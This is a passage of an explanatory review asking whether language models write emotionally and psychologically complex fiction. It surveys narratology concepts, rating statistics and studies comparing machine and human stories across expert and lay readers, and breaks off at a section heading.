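# Can language models write emotionally and psychologically complex fiction? The evidence

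## What inner life, emotional precision and coherence mean in fiction

Researchers disagree about whether large language models, computer programs that learn to predict text, can write stories as emotionally and psychologically complex as good human fiction. In *Measuring Psychological Depth in Language Models* (Harel-Canada, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), five students rated very short stories, and those by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, equalled or beat popular stories from Reddit. In *SAGE* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), a language model scored longer stories, with Chekhov, Kafka and Woolf among the human authors, and the machine-written stories scored below even pulp magazine fiction. Both results can be true because the studies used different human stories for comparison, different judges, different story lengths and different models. They also meant different things by depth, which is easy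 to miss in a table of results because the column headings are ordinary words like "emotion" and "complexity".

### Interiority

Interiority is how much access a story gives to a character's thoughts, feelings and motives. Much of the vocabulary for it comes from the literary scholar Dorrit Cohn, whose *Transparent Minds* (1978) classified the ways a narrator can present consciousness. *Speech Representation*, an entry in the online *Living Handbook of Narratology*, distinguishes three basic forms. A narrator can quote a thought (She thought, "I can't face him today"), report it (She thought that she could not face him that day), or use the character's own wording without quotation marks or "she thought" (No, she couldn't face him today). Critics call the last form free indirect style, and Cohn called it narrated monologue. The past tense and the "she" belong to the narrator, while the "No"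 and the "today" belong to the character, so a reader hears two voices in one sentence. Novelists use this to create sympathy and, just as often, irony.

In reported thought, which Cohn called psycho-narration, a narrator analyses a character's mind, including habits and wishes the character has never put into words, as in "For years she had arranged her days so as not to meet him." Quoted thought couldn't convey this, because the character doesn't know it. Scholars still disagree about where the boundaries of these categories lie. Maziarczyk and Teske (2026), in *Narrative Form and Mentality in Contemporary Fiction*, want to merge narrated monologue into psycho-narration.

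Stream of consciousness is better understood as a kind of content than as a fourth technique. It consists of free association, with quick shifts between what a character sees, remembers and expects. Joyce produces it in *Ulysses* with an interior monologue for Molly Bloom that runs on without a narrator's framing, while Woolf uses free indirect style in *Mrs. Dalloway*.

All of this treats the mind as silent speech, but the narrative theorist Alan Palmer objected that much of a fictional mind isn't speech at all. He argued that thought and action form a continuum, so a character who crosses the street to avoid someone has shown a mind without thinking a single sentence. Anyone scoring interiority has to decide how to treat such cases. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) rated passages from 1 to 5 separately for perspective,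 internal emotion and internal cognition. In their scheme, a narrator's shaking hands count towards emotion, but direct access to the feeling counts for more. The rule is sensible, but it gives lower scores to writers who convey emotion entirely through behaviour.

### Emotional granularity and affective complexity

The term "emotional granularity" first described people. According to *The Role of Emotional Granularity in Critical Reflexivity*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett took the word "granularity" in the 1990s from computer science and physics, where it means level of detail. *Emotional Granularity Increases With Intensive Ambulatory Assessment* (Hoemann, Barrett and Quigley, 2021) defines emotional granularity as the ability to create instances of emotion that are "precise and context-specific". To measure it, psychologists ask people to rate many events from their daily lives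 on a list of emotion words (18 in that study), then check how closely the ratings for different words rise and fall together. In an example from *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, one person feels angry over a missed promotion, afraid after bad news about health and sad after criticism. A person with low granularity reports about the same amount of all three emotions each time.

In fiction, granularity is how precisely a story distinguishes one emotion from another, such as shame from guilt or regret. Wang and Zhou define it as the precision and differentiation of a story's emotional vocabulary. Their definition includes the emotion words from Barrett's measure but leaves out the events that prompt them. A story can do badly on Barrett's measure even if its characters name their feelings. For example, a heroine might be "bereft and desolate" at a funeral and again when she misses a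 train. Her vocabulary is rich, but by Barrett's measure she has almost no granularity, because she feels the same cluster of emotions whatever happens to her. A judge has to compare scenes to catch this.

Emotional precision can belong to the narration rather than the character. Wang and Zhou observe that in Katherine Mansfield's "Miss Brill", the narration draws much finer distinctions than Miss Brill could report about herself.

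Affective complexity is the presence of several emotions at once, including contradictory ones. Hoemann and colleagues distinguish it from emotional precision. A man whose difficult father has just died may feel a complex mix of relief, guilt and grief, yet manage to say only that he feels strange. A woman who can say that she is envious of a colleague, not jealous, has a simple feeling and names it precisely.

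### Narrative coherence

Narrative coherence is how well events, characters and emotions follow from one another across a story. Linguists distinguish it from cohesion, the visible links between sentences such as pronouns and repeated words. The Living Handbook of Narratology's *Coherence* uses an example from the linguists Gillian Brown and George Yule, in which one member of a couple says the doorbell is ringing and the other replies, "I'm in the bath." No word links the two remarks, but the exchange is easy to follow. A story can also be cohesive without being coherent, if it is clear what every pronoun refers to but the events happen for no reason.

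Readers supply much of a story's coherence. Brown and Yule held that people assume a text makes sense until the evidence against it is overwhelming. Readers also expect a character to stay emotionally consistent, within limits that the story can widen by giving reasons for a change. Wang and Zhou score only emotional coherence, asking whether feelings grow out of the situation, so a story with a plot hole could still pass their test.

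### Three works that pull these qualities apart

In an appendix, Wang and Zhou label eight well-known works high, medium or low on each quality.

| Work | Affective complexity | Interiority | Emotional granularity | Emotional coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemingway, "Hills Like White Elephants" | High | Low | Low | High |
| Woolf, *Mrs. Dalloway* | High | High | High | High |
| Carver, "Cathedral" | Low, rising to high | Low | Low | High |
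| Kafka, "The Metamorphosis" | Medium | Low | Low | High |
| Mansfield, "Miss Brill" | Medium | High | High | High |
| Munro, "Runaway" | High | High | High | High |
| Proust, *In Search of Lost Time* | High | High | Medium | High |
| Ferrante, Neapolitan Novels | High | High | High | High |

In Hemingway's *Hills Like White Elephants* (1927), an American man at a Spanish railway station presses a young woman to have an operation that neither of them names. Most readers take it to be an abortion. The narration names no emotions and stays almost entirely outside both characters' heads. The few exceptions are that the woman sees the river through the trees, she smiles at the waitress "to thank her", and the other passengers are "waiting reasonably" for the train, which sounds like the man's opinion. The theorist Gérard Genette called this kind of narration external focalization, in which, as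 Niederhoff explains in *Focalization* (2011), the narrator says less than the character knows. The woman's fear, resentment and attachment still come through in what she says. She agrees to the operation "Because I don't care about me", asks the man to stop talking with seven "please"s in a row, and ends by telling him "I feel fine."

Counting emotion words would give a badly wrong picture of this story. The word "fine" occurs six times in the dialogue, along with "happy", "love" and "lovely", which would suggest a contented couple on holiday.

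In Woolf's *Mrs. Dalloway* (1925), by contrast, the reader has access to Clarissa Dalloway's thoughts from the first page. As she goes out to buy flowers for a party, the exclamations "What a lark! What a plunge!" are hers, though no "she thought" introduces them. Within a few lines, her delight brings back a morning when she was eighteen and felt that "something awful was about to happen". Crossing London, she feels "very young; at the same time unspeakably aged". Her feelings are both mixed and exact. When she remembers Peter Walsh, whom she refused to marry, she separates the grief and anguish she carried for years from the horror of the moment at a concert when someone told her that he had married. She hates Miss Kilman, her daughter's companion, but recognises that she hates the idea of the woman rather than the woman herself.

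The husband who narrates Carver's *Cathedral* lacks precise words for his feelings. When his wife's blind friend is coming to stay, he says "I wasn't enthusiastic about his visit" and that the man's "being blind bothered me". The critical entry *Cathedral by Raymond Carver, 1983* describes Carver's characters generally as unable to "speak their thoughts in words". By the end of the evening, the narrator is drawing a cathedral with his eyes shut and the blind man's hand on his. "He changes; he grows," Carver said of him in an interview that The Dish's *A Short Story For Saturday* (2014) quotes. Wang and Zhou rate the emotional coherence high because the marriage, the narrator's defensiveness and the visitor's patience have prepared the change, and the narrator's flat vocabulary does not weaken it.

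Their low mark for interiority here is debatable. The first-person narrator tells the reader what he thinks from the opening lines, but he lacks insight. "Access to a mind" can mean hearing its thoughts or understanding them, and a judge who hasn't decided which will score "Cathedral" inconsistently.

Wang and Zhou do not explain how they assigned the labels, so the labels are best read as two informed readers' judgments. The Hemingway example alone is enough to support the claim that complexity and interiority do not always go together. The labels are weaker evidence about the other pairs. Interiority and granularity go together in seven of the eight works, with Proust the mild exception. Coherence is high in all eight, as one would expect of a list of classics. The list therefore leaves out the case that matters most for judging machine fiction, a story full of precisely named feelings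 that the plot does not justify.

Still, the Hemingway and Carver stories show that depth can't be measured by counting emotion words or checking how varied they are, since both stories would rank low. Adding more feeling doesn't reliably help either. Harel-Canada and colleagues, reviewing research on readers, warn that more emotional content can weaken their response.

### Depth in the text, in the reader and in the author

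"Hills Like White Elephants" names very little of the feeling it conveys. Most of that feeling arises in the reader, who works out what the word "fine" is covering. Depth in fiction can mean three things. Depth in the text is what a critic can point to, such as a passage of free indirect style, a contradiction or a prepared change of heart. Depth felt by the reader is a response, and it varies from reader to reader. Depth in the author is what the writer understood or went through.

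Studies that seem to measure the same thing often measure different members of this trio. Harel-Canada and colleagues based their Psychological Depth Scale on reader-response criticism, which focuses on how sentences affect readers, so their students rated qualities like empathy and engagement. Wang and Zhou's definitions concern the text, and their judge was a program that could score a story without being moved by it. A sentimental story that spells out every emotion might score well with such a judge but leave human readers unmoved. Readers' responses can mislead too. If readers charitably fill in missing coherence, as Brown and Yule thought, they may also fill in missing feeling, and then a strong response is poor evidence of what the writer put there.

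Neither ratings nor close reading can directly show what a writer experiences. That gap may matter less if fictional minds, like fictional dialogue, are effects of convention, selection and context, a possibility raised in the Living Handbook of Narratology entry. Readers find dialogue in novels lifelike even though it is nothing like a transcript of real talk. If fictional minds work similarly, a writer needs command of the conventions, and whether the writer also needs a mind like the character's is a separate question. Much recent scholarship works from the opposing assumption that fictional minds follow the pattern of real ones.

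### How a language model writes a story

A language model writes one token, meaning a word or piece of a word, at a time. In pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts each next token well. To write, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the story ends. A model at this stage will continue a forum post as readily as a novel. In post-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers and reward the responses that human raters or other models prefer. This produces an assistant that follows a request for a story, and it also gives the assistant a default manner. A flat story may therefore result from the pretraining text, the raters' preferences, or just a thin request. Johnson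 and colleagues studied Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens for training models, and found narrative qualities spread very unevenly across its sources. On that basis, they suspect that pretraining's role is underrated and suggest that the mixture of texts, as well as preference training, may contribute to the known weakness of machine storytelling.

### Three statistics

Studies of machine fiction rest on ratings, and the first thing to know about ratings is whether the raters agree. Krippendorff's alpha measures this inter-rater agreement. It compares the disagreement between judges of the same story with the disagreement that would arise if the ratings were shuffled among the stories:

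alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two readers score three stories for interiority. The first gives 1, 3 and 5, and the second gives 2, 3 and 4. The squared gaps between their scores for each story are 1, 0 and 1, an average of about 0.67. Across all fifteen pairs among the six scores, the average squared gap is 4. Alpha, which measures agreement, is 1 − 0.67 ÷ 4, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The students in Harel-Canada and colleagues' study averaged 0.72 on a version of the formula for ranked categories. An alpha that high shows that the students shared a standard, but not that the standard was a good one.

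Correlation is a weaker standard than agreement. It measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If one judge gives three stories 2, 3 and 4 and a stricter judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the judges never gave any story the same score. Alpha for the same six numbers is only about 0.55. Wang and Zhou found a similar pattern when they ran a second model judge, which ranked stories much as the first had but scored them about half a point lower. That difference matters little to a researcher who only wants to know which story is better, but it is a problem for one who wants to say that a machine story deserves a 3.4.

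Cohen's d measures the gap between two groups as the difference between their averages divided by their typical spread. If human stories average 4.0, machine stories average 3.5, and scores in each group typically stray 0.5 from the average, d is 1. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average human story scores higher than about 84 percent of the machine stories. With the same averages and a spread of 0.25, d would be 2. A large d can therefore come from a wide gap or from very uniform scores, and telling which requires both the averages and the spreads.

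## Ratings by trained readers and professional writers

Harel-Canada and colleagues built the Psychological Depth Scale, on which GPT-4 matched or beat Reddit's writers, to measure what a story does to its reader. They read 95 articles and books on narrative quality and readers' responses, and took from them 143 criteria for judging a story. Many of these overlapped, so the researchers grouped similar ones until five remained:

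- Empathy: readers identify with the characters and take on their point of view.
- Engagement: the story holds readers' attention.
- Emotion provocation: the story stirs strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant.
- Authenticity: the story seems true to human experience.
- Narrative complexity: the storyline and characters are intricate.

The scales' labels don't quite match what raters had to judge. For narrative complexity, the instructions told raters to consider whether characters had several sides and inner conflicts, which is closer to affective complexity than to plot. For emotion provocation, raters also considered whether the writing explored the nuances of the characters' feelings, so a high score combines the rater's own response with a judgment of craft.

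### GPT-4 against Reddit

The human stories came from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where one person posts a premise, others reply with stories and readers vote. In one premise, a severely depressed person receives a service dog that turns out to be even more depressed. The researchers collected replies to 15 premises and sorted them by votes into three tiers that averaged 1,434, 263 and 9 upvotes. They had GPT-4 and four smaller, openly available models write stories from the same premises.

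The researchers chose five UCLA undergraduates in English and psychology from 47 applicants and gave them a tutorial. They paid each student $100 to rate 97 stories of about 450 words, scoring each component from 1 to 5. The work took nearly eight hours on average, and four of the five said they had felt tired.

The raters' agreement was similar on all five components, with alphas from 0.70 to 0.74. The tutorial probably helped, and the mixture of stories may have too. Alpha rises when a set contains both very weak and very strong work, because the disagreement expected by chance is larger. This set ranged from GPT-4's stories to those of a small Llama 2 model that, with one of the prompts, needed 139 attempts on average to produce a story of the right length. The scale doesn't always produce such agreement, which fell to 0.07 in a 2026 study that reused it.

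| Component | GPT-4 | Top-voted Reddit | Middle-voted Reddit | Low-voted Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.68 | 2.95 | 2.93 | 2.07 |
| Narrative complexity | 3.80 | 2.95 | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| Authenticity | 3.89 | 3.60 | 3.53 | 2.73 |
| Engagement | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.80 | 3.27 |
| Emotion provocation | 3.53 | 3.65 | 3.27 | 2.67 |

GPT-4's lead over the top-voted stories was statistically significant only for empathy and narrative complexity, with Cohen's d values of about 0.6 and 0.8. The other four models averaged between 2.4 and 3.1 on every component, so in late 2023 GPT-4's result did not extend to language models in general.

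The comparison also rests on very few human stories. Every average for the top-voted group is a multiple of 0.05, the pattern that twenty ratings produce, which means five students rated four stories. Similar arithmetic gives three stories in each of the lower tiers and eighteen by GPT-4. Twenty ratings of four stories are much weaker evidence about Reddit's best writers than twenty ratings of twenty stories would be, and one more good story could have changed the averages a lot.

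Among the best-rated stories, the students valued both stated and implied emotion, but they gave higher marks for narrative complexity to explicit philosophising. GPT-4's highest-rated story, which scored 4.4 overall, responds to a premise in which a newcomer to a pleasant afterlife learns that it is hell. A demon explains the place in a speech that states the story's emotional idea outright and includes the line "Regret is our eternal bondage". A top-voted human story about the depressed dog scored 4.2 overall. Its narrator mentions in passing that talking to the dog is like talking to his daughter, who "had been gone for a year now", and says nothing more about her, leaving the reader to find the main source of the story's grief. The students gave it 4.6 for empathy but only 3.2 for narrative complexity, compared with 4.4 for the GPT-4 story.

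The students were poor at guessing who had written each story. They were right 56 percent of the time overall and 27 percent of the time on GPT-4's stories. About nine in ten of the stories came from models, so a student who answered "machine" every time would have done far better. Some of the errors came from treating nuance and creativity as signs of a human author, since 94 percent of GPT-4's stories drew at least one comment about nuance. One student took misused semicolons as a human trait. Tidy moral lessons and generic character names were better clues to a machine author, but GPT-4 mostly avoided them.

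### The New Yorker test

Professional readers gave almost the opposite verdict on models of the same period. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) reduced 12 stories from *The New Yorker*, by writers including Haruki Murakami and the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, to one-sentence plots. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story from every plot, which produced 36 machine stories to compare with the 12 human ones. The stories averaged about 1,400 words.

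The researchers adapted the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, a standard psychological test with tasks such as inventing unusual uses for objects. Eight writers and teachers of writing proposed 126 ways to judge a story's creativity, which the researchers condensed into 14 yes-or-no questions. Ten other experts then judged the stories. They were lecturers and professors of creative writing, literary agents, and writers with a master's degree (MFA) in creative writing. Three of them read each story without knowing its author, answered all 14 questions and justified every answer.

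Each test is a yes-or-no question, and a story's score is the number of questions that get a "yes". The New Yorker stories passed 84.7 percent of the tests, or about 12 of the 14. Claude's passed 30.0 percent, GPT-4's 27.9 percent and GPT-3.5's 8.7 percent. The often-quoted figure of "3 to 10 times" is the ratio of these pass rates, not a broader measure of how much more creative experts found the human stories. A story that narrowly fails a test gets the same score on it as one that fails badly.

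The separate tests are more informative than the total:

| Test | New Yorker | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Expert agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 91.7% | 55.6% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 0.27 |
| Balance of inner life and outward action | 91.7% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 16.7% | 0.32 |
| Character development | 61.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 0.31 |
| Surface meaning and subtext | 88.9% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 2.8% | 0.66 |

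The experts agreed only moderately on most single questions, with an average kappa of 0.41 (kappa is read on the same scale as alpha). They agreed least about coherence, interiority and character, and much more about subtext, where the machine stories also did worst. Their totals were more consistent than their single answers, and their counts of passed tests correlated at 0.69.

The 14 questions used by Chakrabarty and colleagues favour a particular kind of well-made story, and the researchers acknowledge that their panel's background in "highbrow" fiction influenced the questions. Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants", which they used to explain the question about subtext, would surely pass that question but might well fail the one about interiority, which calls for "a good balance between interiority and exteriority". Another problem is that the eight experts who proposed the criteria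 refined them after reading a sample story from *The New Yorker*.

Still, when the experts ranked the four stories in each group simply by preference rather than by the questions, they put the human one first 89 percent of the time. In their comments, they complained that machine characters explained their feelings to each other in full. One cited a character who asks, "How do we navigate this complexity without unraveling everything we've built?" and called such lines clumsy exposition aimed at the reader. Others described meaningless metaphors, and endings that moved from the characters to their legacy and the wider world.

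### A novelist against GPT-4

The New Yorker comparison was uneven because the human authors invented their stories, while the models expanded a summary of someone else's. *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) gave the same task to GPT-4 Turbo and Patricio Pron, a prize-winning Argentine novelist. Each proposed 30 film titles, then wrote a synopsis of about 600 words for each of the 60 titles. GPT-4 Turbo wrote one set of synopses in Spanish and another in English. Six critics and literary scholars scored the texts from 0 to 3 without knowing who had written them.

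Pron scored higher than GPT-4 on every measure. His average for creativity was 1.94, roughly double GPT-4's in both Spanish and English. The gap was widest for originality of style, where he scored 1.70 against GPT-4's 0.36 in Spanish and 0.63 in English. Experts gave GPT-4's texts the top mark for creativity eleven times, but no text got it from more than one expert.

GPT-4 scored 57 percent higher for originality of style and 45 percent higher for suitability for an anthology when it wrote from Pron's titles rather than its own. This improvement suggests that part of its weakness was its choice of subject. Pron did slightly better on some measures with GPT-4's titles, which he disliked so much that he "tried to take them in completely different directions".

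The critics also got better at spotting GPT-4's texts as they read more, though nobody told them whether they were right. The contest is only indirect evidence about emotional depth, because a synopsis summarizes a film's plot, with little room for a character's thoughts, and the critics scored attractiveness, originality and voice.

### Ordinary writers and five-sentence stories

Pron and the New Yorker authors are far better writers than most people. For a fairer comparison with ordinary people, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2024) matched 60 models against 60 adults in Britain recruited through an online panel. Each participant and model was told to write stories of up to five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and to avoid the obvious plot. After removing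 unusable entries, the researchers had 431 stories.

Two groups of people then rated them from 1 to 5, with opposite results:

| Raters | Human stories, creativity | Machine stories, creativity | Correct guesses of authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "experts" | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| 96 non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |

Both gaps are very large. Experts favoured the human stories with a Cohen's d of about 1.9, and non-experts favoured the machine stories with a d of about 1.5. These figures are larger than they would be for single ratings, because combining several raters' scores for each story narrows the spread.

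The researchers also measured the texts automatically, and found that people's stories were more novel, surprising and varied, while the models' stories were longer and had more complicated sentences. The experts' ratings broadly followed the measures that favoured people. The best predictor of a high expert rating was how much a story differed in meaning from others based on the same three words. Non-experts tended to rate such stories lower, and to prefer stories with a greater number of different words. Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that untrained readers can mistake elaborate language for creativity.

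That may be right, but the two groups also differed in how much they read. The experts were two psychology graduate students with some experience of creative writing, so they were hardly more literary than the UCLA undergraduates. But they read all 431 stories, while the non-experts rated a subset, which works out to about 14 stories each. Someone who reads hundreds of machine stories based on the same four sets of words will notice how often they open with "in the heart of a", while someone who reads 14 may see nothing wrong with the phrase. The automatic measure of variety also scores each story against all the others. Some of the split could therefore come from how much each group had read rather than from a difference in taste.

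Non-experts guessed correctly 81 percent of the time whether a person or a machine had written a story, so mostly they knew or suspected which stories were machine-written. They still rated those stories higher, so mistaking them for human work does not explain the preference.

### Expert ratings from 2025 and 2026

All of those ratings are of models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Llama 2 are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. *Art or Artifice?* remains useful mainly because later researchers are still working on its questions. *Fabula* (2026), on a storytelling assistant designed with writers, repeats the earlier paper's complaints about cliché, missing subtext and moralising endings, and adds that newer models' creative skills appear to be improving.

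The most careful recent comparison is Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026). They recruited 28 writers, nearly all with an MFA or studying for one, and many published in good literary magazines. They gave these writers and three language models the same assignments, each to write 200 to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Ottessa Moshfegh. The 28 writers and 131 lay readers then judged the results. Each judge saw a human passage and a machine passage without labels, chose one and explained why.

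When the models worked only from a prompt, the expert judges chose the human passage 82.7 percent of the time, while lay judges preferred the model's passage. The experts' preference reversed once the researchers had trained models on each author's complete works. In explaining their choices, lay judges wrote about flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, and when they mentioned emotional impact they rarely said what had caused it. Experts wrote about narrative voice and character interiority, and connected particular images or sentences to the meaning of the whole passage.

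*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) seems to report the same project in more detail, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation. It used 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers. When the machine passages came from prompting alone, the MFA readers' odds of choosing them for writing quality were about one-eighth of their odds of choosing the human ones. General readers chose the machine passage in 50 to 62 percent of trials, depending on the model.

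The general readers preferred machine prose only on average, and their individual tastes hardly overlapped. Their kappa for writing quality was 0.08, meaning that two of them given the same pair of passages agreed barely more often than chance would predict. Among the MFA readers, kappa was 0.41. Their shared standard is less surprising given that they had trained in similar programmes and that members of the same group wrote the human passages.

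### Testing the explanations

Harel-Canada and colleagues offered reasons why their results and those of *Art or Artifice?* conflict. Their stories were shorter (450 words versus 1,400), their premises and prompts were richer, and they did not make models stretch a draft to a set length. Differences in the raters and in the human-written stories used for comparison could also explain the conflict.

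Length explains little of the experts' preference, since they favoured human writing at five sentences, at 200 to 450 words and at 600 words. But making the models lengthen their stories may have made the writing worse. In *Art or Artifice?*, the models' drafts were 20 to 50 percent too short, so the researchers had the models expand them to within 200 words of the human story, which took up to 20 rounds. This could explain several of the experts' complaints. One said that after the climax, a machine story "just plateaus until the thing finally ends", and others mentioned repetition and characters who appeared and vanished. The comparison with New Yorker stories therefore probably exaggerates how incoherent those models were, though the expansion is a less likely explanation for dialogue without subtext.

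The average scores do not show how much the prompts matter. Harel-Canada and colleagues used two, and switching between them changed the models' depth ratings by about 1 percent on average. The two prompts were therefore about equally good, but the comparison does not show how much either one improved on a plain request. One of them told the model it was an award-winning writer whose stories were "a complex tapestry of relationships, emotions, and conflicts", which is close to a description of the qualities on the rating form. The Reddit writers had no such brief and were often trying to be funny. The student raters mentioned humour in their comments on half of the top-voted stories and only 6 percent of GPT-4's. A comic answer to a comic premise will tend to do badly on empathy, one of the two components on which GPT-4 had a significant lead.

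Telling models that they are experts in fiction doesn't seem to help much. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried this in early trials, and also tried showing the models a New Yorker story, but saw no appreciable improvement. The lead in the Reddit comparison more likely came from telling the model which qualities to aim for, and GPT-4's gains from Pron's titles also suggest that the content of the request matters.

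Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five earlier datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 raters. Business students judging film synopses preferred the machine text to that of average writers 57.6 percent of the time. The figure was 23.0 percent for literature students, 13.1 percent for the critics in the Pron contest and 2.2 percent for the professionals in the New Yorker comparison. The raters become more expert along that list, but the human writers also become better, so either change could explain the decline.

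Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno favour differences between readers as the explanation for conflicting ratings. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and variety of topics, and trained a small statistical model to predict each reader's preferences from them. The readers fell into two clusters. The first, mostly lay readers, gave weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The second, mostly experts, gave more weight to themes, rhythm and changes in emotion, and the human texts they favoured were less cheerful on average and more emotionally varied. But each group of raters had read only its own set of stories, so the apparent differences between readers could come from differences between the datasets.

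Studies in which both kinds of reader judged the same texts avoid this problem. Sorting the results by writer and by rater shows how much they add:

| Human writers | Lay raters preferred | Raters with some training preferred | Professional writers and critics preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Machine (Ismayilzada and colleagues) | Human (Ismayilzada and colleagues); GPT-4, or a tie (Harel-Canada and colleagues) | Not tested |
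| Trained or professional writers | Machine (Chakrabarty and Dhillon) | Not tested | Human (*Art or Artifice?*; *Pron vs Prompt*; Chakrabarty and Dhillon) |

Within each column, raters preferred the same side whatever the quality of the human writers. Lay raters, for example, chose the machine's writing over that of both amateurs and MFA writers. Across the rows, the preference changes with the type of rater, and in two studies the different raters were judging the same texts. Expertise is therefore the best single explanation for the conflicting results, although the quality of the human writing still affects the size of the gap. In the Reddit comparison, GPT-4 led the low-voted stories by much more than the top-voted ones.

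Ratings depend on the judge, and a model judge can score machine fiction above stories that magazine editors chose to publish. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) reports that on EQ-Bench, a widely used benchmark for machine fiction that relies on a model judge, leading models scored 81 to 84, while human stories, including New Yorker fiction, scored 44 to 78.

Experts can often tell which texts a machine wrote, so ratings meant to be blind often aren't, which complicates the case for relying on expert judgment. The two graduate students in the five-sentence study identified the author 94 percent of the time, and the New Yorker judges attributed more than 80 percent of the GPT stories to AI. A judge who thinks poorly of machine writing could mark down whatever sounds like it. But this bias can't fully explain the low scores, because the New Yorker judges attributed Claude 1.3's stories to amateurs more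 often than to AI, and those stories still passed only 30 percent of the tests. The MFA judges also changed their verdict when models were trained on an author's books, which suggests that they were responding to the prose.

The other complication is that two small groups of students with similar backgrounds disagreed (middle column). The psychology graduates preferred ordinary people's five-sentence stories, while the UCLA undergraduates rated GPT-4's stories as high as top-voted Reddit stories or higher. The choice of models may explain part of this. Ismayilzada and colleagues averaged over 60 models of very different sizes, while Harel-Canada and colleagues reported GPT-4 separately, and their students preferred the top-voted human stories to the other four models' on nearly every component. The question may also have mattered, since the psychology graduates rated creativity and the UCLA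 undergraduates rated what a story made them feel. Having professional writers rate amateur and machine stories on both scales would fill the empty cell in the top row and show whether experts dislike machine fiction itself or only rank it below professional work.

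## Experiments on general readers

General readers who prefer an AI-written story may like the writing itself, or they may be influenced by their guess about who wrote it. Psychologists can separate these effects by giving different people the same story under different author labels and comparing the ratings.

### The Villanova experiments

*Bot or not* (2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, reports three experiments. For the first, they paired three short stories by human authors with three generated by OpenAI's ChatGPT, and gave each of 1,682 adults one of the six. (The number is 1,498 in an earlier preprint.) They told half of the readers the truth about whether a human or a machine had written their story, and told the other half the opposite. This made four groups, one for each combination of actual and stated author.

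Readers then rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was. According to the Beijing News (新京报) report *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), the questions covered attention, involvement, emotional engagement and mental imagery. This is close to the usual definition of transportation, or absorption in a story, which combines attention, imagery and feeling.

Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that AI-written stories scored about 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement. Ratings rose about 3 percent when readers believed a person had written the story. Readers gave the highest ratings to AI-written stories that they believed were by a person, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

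If the effects of text and label on quality ratings add up, and a human story labeled as machine-written is rated 100, the same story labeled as human-written would be rated 103. A machine story would be rated 106 with a machine label and 109 with a human label. With accurate labels on both, the machine story would still lead by about 3 points, half its lead if both stories had the same label.

Percentages like these don't give an effect size because they leave out how much ratings vary. On an average rating of 5, a 6 percent gain is 0.3 points, which would be a small effect (d = 0.25) if the standard deviation were 1.2 points.

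### Many readers, three pairs of stories

Each of the six stories had about 280 readers, which is plenty for judging those stories. But the experiment included only three pairs, which limits what it can show about machine fiction in general.

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose the machine version beat the human one by 0.6 points in the first pair and 0.4 in the second, and lost by 0.1 in the third. The average lead is 0.3. With 841 readers on each side and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error from sampling readers is about 0.11, so the lead for these stories is between roughly 0.2 and 0.4. A researcher could be confident that other readers of the same stories would also rate the machine versions higher on average.

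The three pairs can also be treated as a sample of all the pairs the researchers might have used. Because there are only three leads and they vary a lot (0.6, 0.4 and −0.1), the standard calculation gives a range for the average lead of about −0.6 to 1.2, so machine stories could be clearly worse. Ten times as many readers would narrow the first range but barely change this one, which depends on the number of stories. Even if the machine had won all three pairs, that would happen by chance one time in eight if each side were equally likely to win each pair.

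The way the researchers produced the machine stories also limits the evidence, because a model that is given a writer's story and produces its own version doesn't have to invent the premise. Much of a story's emotional complexity can already be in the premise. For example, the idea of a widow trying to teach her late husband's parrot to stop speaking in his voice already combines grief with irritation.

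Suppose readers give the widow's story 3 points for premise and plot and 2 for prose, a total of 5. The machine version keeps the 3 points and gets 2.3 for its smoother prose, so it wins with 5.3. If the same model had to find its own premise and plot, worth perhaps 2 points, it would score 4.3 and lose. An experiment that tests only the derived version can't rule out that the model would lose without the borrowed material. How much the model benefits depends on what the researchers give it, since a full text supplies far more than a bare theme. GPT-4 got better marks when it wrote from Patricio Pron's titles, which suggests that even a title helps. Borrowing can also lower the score if the model handles the plot badly.

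Researchers at the University of Florida had ChatGPT write a story of about 1,000 words, then edited it themselves, keeping the storyline and adding metaphor, simile and vivid imagery (University of Florida, *AI- or Human-Written Scripts?*). The 260 American adults tested in May 2023 understood the two versions equally well and felt equally engaged by them (Institute for Public Relations, *Do People Like Scripts Written by Humans or AI Better*). This is weak evidence that machine fiction matches human fiction, because the "human" story was an edited version of the machine's. It does suggest that adding figurative language to a finished plot does little to absorb someone who spends three minutes reading it.

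### Two hundred stories from Würzburg

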